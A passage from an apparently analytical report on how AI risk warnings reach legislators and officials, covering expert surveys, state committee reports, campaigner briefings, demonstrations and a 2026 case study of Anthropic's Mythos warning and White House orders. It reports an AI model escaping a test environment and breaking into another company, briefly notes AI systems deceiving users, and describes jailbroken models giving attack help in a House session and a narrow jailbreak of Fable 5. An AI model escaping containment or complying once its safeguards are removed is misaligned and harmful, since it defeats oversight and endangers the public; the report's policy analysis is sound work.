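The panel was so small that one person changing their mind would move a result by four or five percentage points. Ojanen and colleagues also pool the policymakers' answers with everyone else's, so readers can't tell from the published results whether officials differed from academics. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, which may help explain why 80% of the panel opposed relying on industry to regulate itself.

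### What American state committees wrote

Officials' own reports are better evidence of what they notice. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI, and read the reports that 18 of them had published. They recorded every risk the reports mentioned and sorted the mentions into the MIT categories. They then compared the results with the share of research papers in the MIT catalogue that mention each risk:

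| Risk | Research papers | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 37% | 16% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with people's | 48% | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 16% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 40% | 44% |
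| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

In a set of 18 reports, 16% is just three, but the gap for weapons and cyberattacks is still too large to attribute to chance. If the papers' percentages are shares of the 65 documents in the catalogue, a standard comparison of two proportions shows that a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The gap for security vulnerabilities would occur about one time in ten, so it might be due to chance. Migineishvili and colleagues also had no obvious reason to look for neglect of weapons. They study how people use computers and mainly wanted committees to pay more attention to social harms, such as the loss of human control over decisions.

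However, the comparison favours the papers, because the catalogue collects publications that set out to classify AI risks and therefore tend to mention many of them. The state committees had broader aims. Of the 18, 15 wanted to govern AI responsibly, 11 wanted economic growth and 10 wanted better government services, and their reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. A passing mention also counted as much as a full chapter, so the percentages show which risks the committees noticed but are weak evidence of which they would put first.

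The committees seldom made precise proposals, even for the risks they noticed. One recommended that its state "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without saying what the protections should cover. Others called for more study or a permanent committee. The most common remedies were teaching people about AI and assessing systems for risk before and during use. Risk assessments might catch a biased hiring program, but neither remedy would do much to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model.

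### Ethical language in federal strategy

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found a similar drop from concerns raised to solutions proposed in US federal documents. He analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had identified as central to its AI strategy. Using Kingdon's framework, he recorded the problems, events, statistics and proposed solutions in them.

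The documents gave ethics a striking amount of attention for technology policy, mostly in broad statements of purpose. They cited mainly economic and geopolitical events and figures as evidence. Most of the solutions they proposed were research funding, access to data, a larger skilled workforce and responses to military and security problems. Some ethical goals remained because they served another purpose. For example, the documents promoted trustworthy AI partly because consumers would be more willing to adopt it.

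Schiff suggests three explanations, which he calls preliminary. Privacy is easier to turn into policy than inequality because engineers can offer technical fixes for it. Proposals that challenge economic goals may conflict with the values of American policymaking. And agencies tend to interpret a broad principle through the rules and tools they already use.

If these explanations hold, protecting model weights should become policy more easily than fairness does, because RAND's security levels give officials something technical to adopt. But the 63 documents are strategy statements that the government chose, and they leave out most agencies' budgets and rules. They are good evidence of what officials wanted to be seen to prioritise before 2021.

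### Does the public talk first?

Officials might take their priorities from the public instead of from experts. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested this with about 4.9 million Twitter posts on AI by members of the public from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 posts by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Software identified posts and articles that presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition.

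To test whether one group leads another, he used statistical models that look for a pattern in time. Attention has momentum, so if members of Congress post a lot about AI in one period, they will probably post a lot in the next. A model can therefore predict Congress's attention from its own past. The test is whether the prediction improves when the model also includes the public's past attention. In its simplest form:

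Congress now = a + b × Congress before + c × public before

If c is clearly above zero, a rise in public talk tends to come before a rise in Congress's talk, beyond what Congress's own earlier talk would predict. As an invented example, if c were 0.2, ten extra points of public attention in one period would predict two extra points in Congress in the next. Swapping the two groups tests whether Congress leads the public.

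The public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic aspects, but not on ethics, where Schiff had thought the public might matter most.

Members of Congress were interested in ethics. They raised it in 28% of their posts, almost exactly as often as innovation, while the public raised it in only 5%. The similar congressional totals for ethics and innovation also make it unlikely that Schiff missed a lead on ethics just because Congress posted too little about it. Members may have taken their cues on ethics from elsewhere, such as experts, campaigners or one another.

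Schiff warns that the public raising a topic before Congress does not show that it influenced Congress. If a company launches a product on Monday, the public may post about it that day and members of Congress a week later, without having read any of those posts. People who post about AI are also a poor sample of voters, and posting about a topic takes a politician little effort. None of the three frames matches misuse or theft, though the competition frame is the closest because it includes fears of losing to China. Schiff notes that a frame centred on AI safety has since become popular, so public worry about AI-assisted attacks would not necessarily have as little effect as public worry about ethics did.

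### When parties take sides

A priority lasts longer if both parties share it. For the study of polarisation mentioned earlier, Schiff, Robin Jacobson and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, the same population as in the email experiment, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. The questions covered whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, how to balance ethics against innovation and American leadership, and which uses of AI to regulate. The researchers combined the answers with four case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

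They found broad support in both parties, even for some regulation that might have been controversial. They attribute this to the subject being new. Neither party had yet claimed the issue, legislators deferred to academics whom neither side distrusted, and industries that AI was disrupting had their own reasons to want rules.

Four things, in their account, can turn such an issue partisan:

- how people define the problem
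- which policy tools they propose
- who speaks for the proposal
- which existing policy area the issue joins.

Sponsors of a bill can influence the last of these through what the researchers call subsystem shopping. This means choosing a subject area where the bill is likely to find support, much as venue shopping means choosing a sympathetic institution. Legislators may divide over an AI bill presented as consumer protection but unite if the same concern is presented as disaster planning. The researchers think sponsors now have less room to do this, as lobbyists have become better organised and AI has become linked to subjects on which the parties already disagreed.

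The same triggers could affect AI security. Khanna and the Republican committee chairmen all want to reduce the danger from China, but Khanna opposes a ban on Chinese models, while the chairmen want to ban them from federal systems. They may stop agreeing on the problem once they have to choose a policy.

The survey is weak evidence that the parties agreed. Fewer than 2% of the legislators responded, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, although the sample resembled the wider group apart from slightly overrepresenting Republicans. With about 65 offices in each party, a difference of up to 17 percentage points on an evenly split question could be due to chance, so the survey could easily miss a moderate partisan gap. The case studies also tend to understate partisan disagreement, because the researchers looked only at bills that passed and so excluded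 any that failed because of it. However, they chose regulatory laws, on which the parties usually differ, so cooperation on these is stronger evidence of agreement than cooperation on a new task force would be.

### Why the lists differ

Experts and officials differ most clearly on mass harm. Experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks at or near the top in late 2025, while only three state committees mentioned them. The two groups look much more alike on disinformation.

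Eight of the 18 committees mentioned fraud, which is close to the opposite of what research on dread would predict. The specialists, who had to write down probabilities, were the ones who gave the dreaded risks priority.

The division of work between governments may explain part of this pattern. States prosecute fraud and run schools and benefits offices, while the federal government handles foreign spies and most weapons policy. But few committees mentioned cyberattacks or the concentration of power, even though cyberattacks also hit state agencies and hospitals, and state attorneys general can bring competition cases. A committee may also repeat the concerns of the people it hears from. New Jersey's committee took advice from 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. That could explain why it didn't mention corporate power, but it is a weaker explanation for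 why it didn't mention cyberattacks, since technology companies sell protection against them.

Timing is another possible explanation. The state reports date from 2020 to 2025 and the Delphi survey ended in November 2025, both before GLM-5.2 and the bank attacks in South Korea made AI-assisted hacking a more pressing concern. A committee writing now might well put cyberattacks in its first chapter.

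We can't distinguish between these explanations with the data available, because the experts rated risks while the committees only mentioned them, at different times and for different purposes. The European panel ranked safety near the bottom of one list but near the top of another when the question changed, so some of the gap may come from how the priorities were measured. A fairer test would ask the Delphi questions of a few hundred officials from both security agencies and other departments. The panel of 272 included only 12 people who worked for a government, too few to represent officials in general. Even if those 12 were a random sample of officials, the margin of error on a percentage could be as large as 28 points.

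## Reports from briefings and demonstrations

Many of the warnings legislators hear about AI come in private meetings, where researchers can't run experiments or count words. The best evidence comes from campaigners' published accounts of their own meetings. These accounts describe which arguments legislators and staff seemed to accept and what ended conversations, but the campaigners are judging their own results.

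### Who met whom

The earliest account is Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a conversation published on the forum LessWrong. In May and June 2023 Akash, who now posts as Orpheus16, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, most of them fairly junior, while working with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He had expected them to dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction, but found them open-minded and desperate for someone to explain AI. Many seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that somebody else was. About one office in ten was considering a bill of its own or a central role in another office's bill.

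Akash later helped start the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding safety laws. Green-Lowe, its executive director, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years. The total includes many repeat visits, because the group tried to see most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. Green-Lowe published the figure in a May 2025 appeal for donations, when the group had only enough money to last until the end of the month, so he had a strong reason to present its work as a success.

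In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefs legislators on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities and that people might be unable to control, so these briefings are only indirect evidence about warnings of theft or misuse. García Martínez covers her meetings up to May 2025 in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, extends the account to February 2026. By then, 42% of the people she had briefed were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

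| Account | Meetings | Audience | Main request | Result claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, 2023 | 50–70 | Congressional staff, mostly junior | Attention to the risk, and comments on ideas for regulation | About four well-placed allies |
| Center for AI Policy, to May 2025 | 406, many of them repeats | Mostly congressional staff | A law requiring safety audits | Three offices accepted edits to their bills |
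| ControlAI in the UK, to February 2026 | 140 first briefings | 126 with legislators, 14 with staff only | A signature on a statement | Over 100 supporters |

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* gives larger figures of over 200 parliamentarians briefed and over 110 British supporters. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a misleading success rate, because the 200 appear to include legislators in Canada and Germany, where ControlAI had briefed about 50 people by early 2026.

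### What the campaigners say works

All three campaigners found that the people they met wanted to know what they could do. Many staffers asked Akash for draft legislation, and he wished he had brought some. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting. Green-Lowe thinks campaigners wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI but the campaigners had no concrete policy to offer. This view closely matches Kingdon's account of policy windows, though it also suits Green-Lowe's organisation, whose main product was a model bill.

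García Martínez shows legislators a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She lets them read the names instead of asserting the risk on her own authority. Some reply that the company heads are exaggerating to attract investors. She answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to do the same. Legislators take the claim seriously because of the names, but the names don't show how likely the danger is.

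García Martínez also had to start with the basics. By her estimate, 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Others were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. She found that a legislator's party mattered less than whether they had a computing background or had worked on related laws.

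Both groups also said that constituents matter. Congressional offices asked the Center for AI Policy which part of the public it represented and what other groups thought of its proposals. The center brought student teams to Washington partly to have an answer.

### Extinction and the pause

When García Martínez first showed MPs and staffers the statement she wanted legislators to sign, they told her that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the legislators she had briefed had signed it. In Washington, by contrast, Green-Lowe reports that proposals to ban or pause superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposals for mandatory audits led to invitations to return and meet more senior staff. He doesn't say how many meetings included talk of a pause.

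García Martínez and Green-Lowe disagree less than it seems, because García Martínez was testing a description of the danger and Green-Lowe was testing a remedy. People who sign the British statement acknowledge the experts' warning about extinction, agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. They do not ask for a pause or ban. Green-Lowe also got a good reception when he asked for binding rules, so a legislator could easily agree with both campaigners.

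There could still be a real difference between the two countries. But Akash found American staffers willing to take extinction seriously in 2023, even though he rarely made loss of control his main point. ControlAI has also briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on the need for a global ban on superintelligence. Offices evidently still agree to these meetings, but the figure doesn't show how many people were persuaded.

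The audience explains part of the difference. A British legislator can sign a statement on the spot, but a congressional aide can't commit her employer. This may be why ControlAI's meetings led to signatures, while the Center for AI Policy's led to further meetings. Being unelected can't have made members of the Lords much more willing to sign than MPs, since they made up 35% of the people briefed by February 2026 and about 37% of supporters in May. The audience also doesn't explain why the same kind of aide welcomed audits and disliked a pause.

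The size of the request is the explanation that best fits the evidence, since Green-Lowe saw both reactions in the same country and from the same sort of people. By May 2026, 93 members of the Westminster Parliament had signed ControlAI's statement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September that went further, asking the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence. If they were mostly the same people, about a quarter of those who signed the statement did not sign the letter. Canadian MPs and senators have signed a ControlAI statement calling for an international prohibition. A larger request seems to lose some supporters without ending every conversation.

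Green-Lowe was writing in May 2025, and that experience may no longer be a good guide to what Congress will discuss. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Both bills went to committee, and they don't show how a typical office would respond.

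Green-Lowe's preferred remedy has also gained support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The Center for AI Policy had asked for compulsory private audits, backed by an office with the power to block a model. The resemblance supports Green-Lowe's judgement of what Congress might accept, but it doesn't show that his 406 meetings influenced the proposals.

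### What a signature is worth

lgonza and a co-author have tried to measure ControlAI's success. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders. They declare this conflict of interest and say ControlAI commented on their draft. They count 125 supporters of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings. Among legislators who did not already support the campaign when a briefing began, 48.5% went on to sign.

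That rate is much higher than the one in three that García Martínez reported a year earlier. For the average to rise that much, roughly six in ten of the people briefed after May 2025 must have signed. She says that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing her to colleagues, who found it easier to sign after seeing people they trusted do so. But supporters tend to introduce colleagues who are likely to be sympathetic. The pitch may also have improved, or the audience may have become easier to persuade.

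At a rate of 48.5%, the 160 meetings produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, so nearly 50 supporters signed without a meeting or before theirs started. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents account for only five to ten of the 125.

The legislators who agreed to a briefing were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. García Martínez's briefings up to February 2026 reached about 59 MPs or their offices, 9% of the House of Commons, and we don't know how the other 91% would have reacted. She also had no comparison group, and some of her supporters might have reached the same view from the news.

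In place of a comparison group, lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited 94 parliamentarians a year with about three full-time staff. This was slightly ahead of the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, which signed up 87 MPs in a year. However, ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about 47 of its supporters were MPs, or 35 a year, well behind the People's Pledge. But the People's Pledge had experienced political insiders and an issue voters already knew, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for a small group that started without contacts.

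A signature reveals more about a legislator's priorities when they have to risk or give up more to sign. lgonza considers signing this statement fairly risky, because it publicly commits a legislator on an unfamiliar and controversial subject. The staffers who predicted that nobody would sign evidently agreed. But the statement attributes the extinction warning to other people, and its only request is that the government keep a promise. A Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy, and an opposition MP could use it to criticise the government. Signing did not require anyone to vote for anything, spend money or give up another priority.

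A smaller number of supporters did more, which is better evidence of commitment. Supporters spoke in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence.

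The government rejected the ban, and bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government backing. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has also rejected an AI "kill switch". ControlAI mostly meets legislators outside the government, while companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza found that ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The campaign has won attention and public support in Parliament, but it hasn't yet changed the government's position.

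### Demonstrations

García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. Some presenters have built their work on this idea, letting officials watch an AI system do something alarming or use it themselves.

CivAI, a Californian non-profit founded by two software engineers, uses real people in its demonstrations of AI's dangers. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session in Sacramento in May 2025 at which the group showed legislative staff fake emails, images and news stories about real people, made with publicly available tools. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the state assembly, let CivAI imitate his voice and appearance, and called the result "a wake-up call for policymakers". Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, has shown CivAI's material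 to election officials in all 15 of the state's counties, and says more people now tell him they "really get it".

*House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports on a closed session on 22 April 2026 in which members of the House of Representatives could question AI models themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee held the session with NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The presenters used American and foreign models but did not name them. A model with working safeguards refused to help NCITE's researchers plan an attack, while a version without safeguards complied. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

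Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, left the session calling what he had seen "very scary". Members said it had given them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A News quotes Pfluger calling for guardrails on AI and for work with industry to keep children safe. That remedy didn't quite fit the problem, because the models he saw had already lost their guardrails, and users could remove better ones too from an open-weight model. Anthropic's demonstration of its Mythos model to House members the next month led a committee aide to propose a different remedy, which was to give federal agencies access to the best American models (Government Executive, 2026).

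In the best-known demonstration, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a White House briefing. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had prepared the tubes in 2023 with ChatGPT's help. Officials could see the unassembled ingredients a few feet away, which probably made the danger feel much more immediate than a written assessment would have.

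Critics can fairly object that a demonstration shows what is possible, but not how likely it is or how much AI has added. Casagrande's audience could not tell from the box whether a novice could have assembled the ingredients, or whether an expert could have found the same instructions without a chatbot. The randomised laboratory trial with novices suggests that the remaining steps are hard. The House session, like the Boston experiment on pandemic flu, compared models with and without safeguards but not with an ordinary internet search. Members also could not judge whether the answers would have worked. A fast, confident answer is alarming even if it's wrong, and Sunstein expects people to neglect probability when examples are this vivid.

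CivAI's founders respond that they want officials to understand what the technology can do now, and they don't recommend particular policies. The objection also applies less to their examples of fraud and faked images, because people already use AI for both. On the jailbroken models, the House committee cited NCITE's finding that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards. Representative Andy Ogles pointed out that the tools were easy to get, which he thought made misuse more likely. Both points concern how many people might try an attack, but they don't show how many would succeed.

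Casagrande has the strongest reply, because he also did slower work. In his written statement to a Senate forum in December 2023, he wrote that his company, Gryphon Scientific, had spent the year testing models with their developers and running controlled experiments. A demonstration can persuade officials to look at results like these, which they can then use to judge how worried to be. But they may remember the box and never read the results. Presenters could reduce that risk by putting the same questions to a search engine in front of the audience and having an expert mark the answers.

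The effect of a demonstration may also be lost when the people who saw it leave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of President Biden's term. Staff cuts early in President Trump's second term depleted that expertise, and by August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again. There is no evidence that Casagrande's box led to the creation of the original team, and it did not prevent the cuts.

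Real incidents may move legislators more than staged ones. In July 2026, three months after the House session, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran prepared to introduce a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed the incident involving its own models only days earlier. The timing suggests that the incident mattered more than the demonstration, but a bill that appears within days was probably already in preparation. Lieu had also signed the 2023 expert statement on extinction risk from AI, so he was already concerned before either event.

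## Case study: the Mythos warning and the White House in 2026

Campaigners seldom learn what an official does after a briefing, but in 2026 reporters traced one company's warning all the way to the president. Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. By the end of June, President Trump had dropped and then signed an executive order on advanced AI, and his administration had taken two newer Anthropic models offline and then allowed them back online.

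Public documents establish most of the dates and texts. Accounts of who persuaded whom come mainly from officials who spoke anonymously, often about colleagues they disagreed with.

| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Frame | What changed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic told the public, after briefing officials | Defenders need a head start on hackers | Only selected organisations got the model | Company documents |
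| April | Treasury Secretary Bessent told bank chiefs | Cyberattacks on the financial system | Banks heard the warning from the government | Press reports |
| April | Vice President Vance told AI company heads | Small towns can't defend themselves | The White House considered formal oversight | Unnamed people |
| 21 May | David Sacks told Trump | Reviews would help China catch up | Trump dropped the order | Trump gave his reason publicly; unnamed officials described the call |
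| 1–2 June | Senior aides told Trump | The government can't put this off forever | Trump signed a slimmer order | Public text; unnamed officials described the persuasion |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic | National security | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline | Anthropic's statement |
| 30 June | Lutnick told the public | The company had worked with the government | Both models could return | Public statements |
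| July | OpenAI told the public | Its own models had broken into another company | Two House members prepared a shutdown bill | Public statements |
| 14 September | Trump told the public | The warnings are a "hoax" | Hopes for a new regulator faded | Public posts; unnamed officials described the lobbying |
| 29 September | Trump and company heads told the public | Companies can police themselves | A voluntary accord | Public document |
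| 19 November | House members told the public | AI safety | A new caucus | Public record |

### A private warning, then a public one

The White House knew about Mythos well before the public did. An official told Politico that the administration learned of the model in February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's uses in attack and defence before any outside organisation received it. A company official quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) said the discussions included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks.

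On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, though not all of them had necessarily been repaired.

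Anthropic presented the problem as urgent. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), it predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. It also offered a remedy that it could start on without a new law, which should have made the warning easier for officials to take up if Kingdon's account is right.

But Anthropic was out of favor with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House told federal agencies to phase out its tools. Anthropic was fighting the decision in court when it announced Mythos. Some of the officials it needed to convince regarded its leaders as "woke doomsters", in the words of Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite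 blacklist*.

### Small-town banks, hospitals and water plants

Scott Bessent presented the warning as a risk to banks. In April he brought the heads of Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to Washington for a closed meeting on AI and cybersecurity, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. He also took his concerns about the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually work on AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that she was receptive and that this helped reopen communication with Anthropic. By 17 April she was planning to meet Dario Amodei (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

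On a call that month with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft, JD Vance said that models like Mythos threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants with attacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined him on the call. This account comes from unnamed sources in *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Mint. In February 2025 Vance had told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. A White House briefing on the new models had since helped change his tone.

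Vance may have been worried before Anthropic said anything in public. CNA's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* relays a CNBC report that he and Bessent questioned company heads about model security a week before the launch. The heads of two security companies were on that call and Musk is not listed as a participant, so it was probably a separate call. If so, the private briefings contributed more to Vance's concern than the headlines did.

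The danger also became less hypothetical in April, when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor, a weak point RAND had listed in its work on protecting model weights. The users could use the model but had not obtained its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But they had got in less than a month after Anthropic restricted access because of the danger.

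By the end of April, the administration was managing Anthropic's release of Mythos as well as listening to the company's warning. Mint reported that officials asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, while the law firm Jones Walker says the administration blocked the expansion on 30 April. Anthropic was already on one government blacklist, so a request may have had nearly the same force as an order.

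Word then spread that the White House was planning formal oversight of the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared it to the way the government approves drugs. Opponents of regulation objected, and Wiles promised on X that the White House would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had led the White House's hands-off AI policy until the spring and was now on an outside advisory council. He said on his podcast that he didn't think Mythos was the existential threat people were treating it as, provided everyone used the tools to improve their security.

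### The order that Trump dropped and then signed

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order, which mostly directed the government to strengthen its own computer systems. One section invited developers to let officials examine their most capable models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would lead the classified tests that decided which models qualified. The draft explicitly ruled out using that section to create a compulsory licence.

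Unnamed officials said that Sacks had called Trump that morning without telling anyone and "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing in practice and let China take the lead. Trump gave a similar reason on the record. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* quotes him as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The similarity makes Sacks's influence plausible, but another source told reporters that Trump simply "hates regulation". If so, the call may only have reminded him of what he already thought.

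Sacks's argument was serious, because the draft reportedly allowed 90 days for a review and a company that took part could fall behind one that didn't. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that opposes heavy regulation, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to examine so many models.

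Many of Trump's supporters did not share this view. Days earlier, the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on the populist right had asked Trump to make testing compulsory. Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of the president's movement favoured regulating AI. An unnamed official told Politico that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the order didn't go far enough. Another official said that all the companies had agreed to comply with it, and that Sacks had supported the work until just before he called.

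Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross spent the following days reviving the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies on unnamed officials, reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it couldn't put off a decision forever, because their models were getting more powerful. At a meeting on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone, Trump decided that the industry would accept a 30-day review. He signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

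*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. Sacks's call therefore seems to have delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review by 60 days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) asks developers for access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. Several press reports said 30 days before public release, which would usually come after sharing with partners.

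WIRED called the order a victory for Wiles, while Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the shorter review the AI industry's "latest victory". CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI. All three can be right, because the aides who wanted an order got one, but companies could ignore it.

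The final order also addresses the small towns Vance had raised. It directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Its examples, "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", nearly match his list from the April call. However, the order provides no new money for these operators. It directs the budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to find software flaws, and makes everything subject to the funds Congress has already approved.

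### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had stronger safeguards against use in hacking. Three days later, the government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

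Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. Axios reported that Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. Published accounts don't establish that this led to the letter, but it would explain how a technical finding reached the Cabinet so quickly.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the basis for the decision. The letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic said that someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Testers from the company, the American government, UK AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours on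 Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

This argument from marginal risk is a good one if the demonstration was all the government had, but outsiders can't tell whether it was. Anthropic was also judging its own product. In April it had warned officials that a model with these abilities was too dangerous for the public. In June it was selling a newer model to the public, and the safeguards made that acceptable. An official who had believed the warning would naturally be alarmed by any report of a flaw in the safeguards, and might not know how to tell a small flaw from a large one.

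The two sides had no agreed way to make that distinction. Anthropic later wrote that there was no accepted scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, and that one would let developers and governments discuss the risks in consistent terms. It began drafting such a scale with partners including Amazon.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process the White House would improvise under pressure and overreact. The June order called for a process, but agencies still had most of their 60 days left to design it when Lutnick's letter arrived. The order's provision against creating a compulsory licence didn't help Anthropic either, because it applied only to the section containing it and Lutnick used export controls. Axios called the result a licensing regime in effect. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted Congress to define it by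 law, with a transparent and fair procedure.

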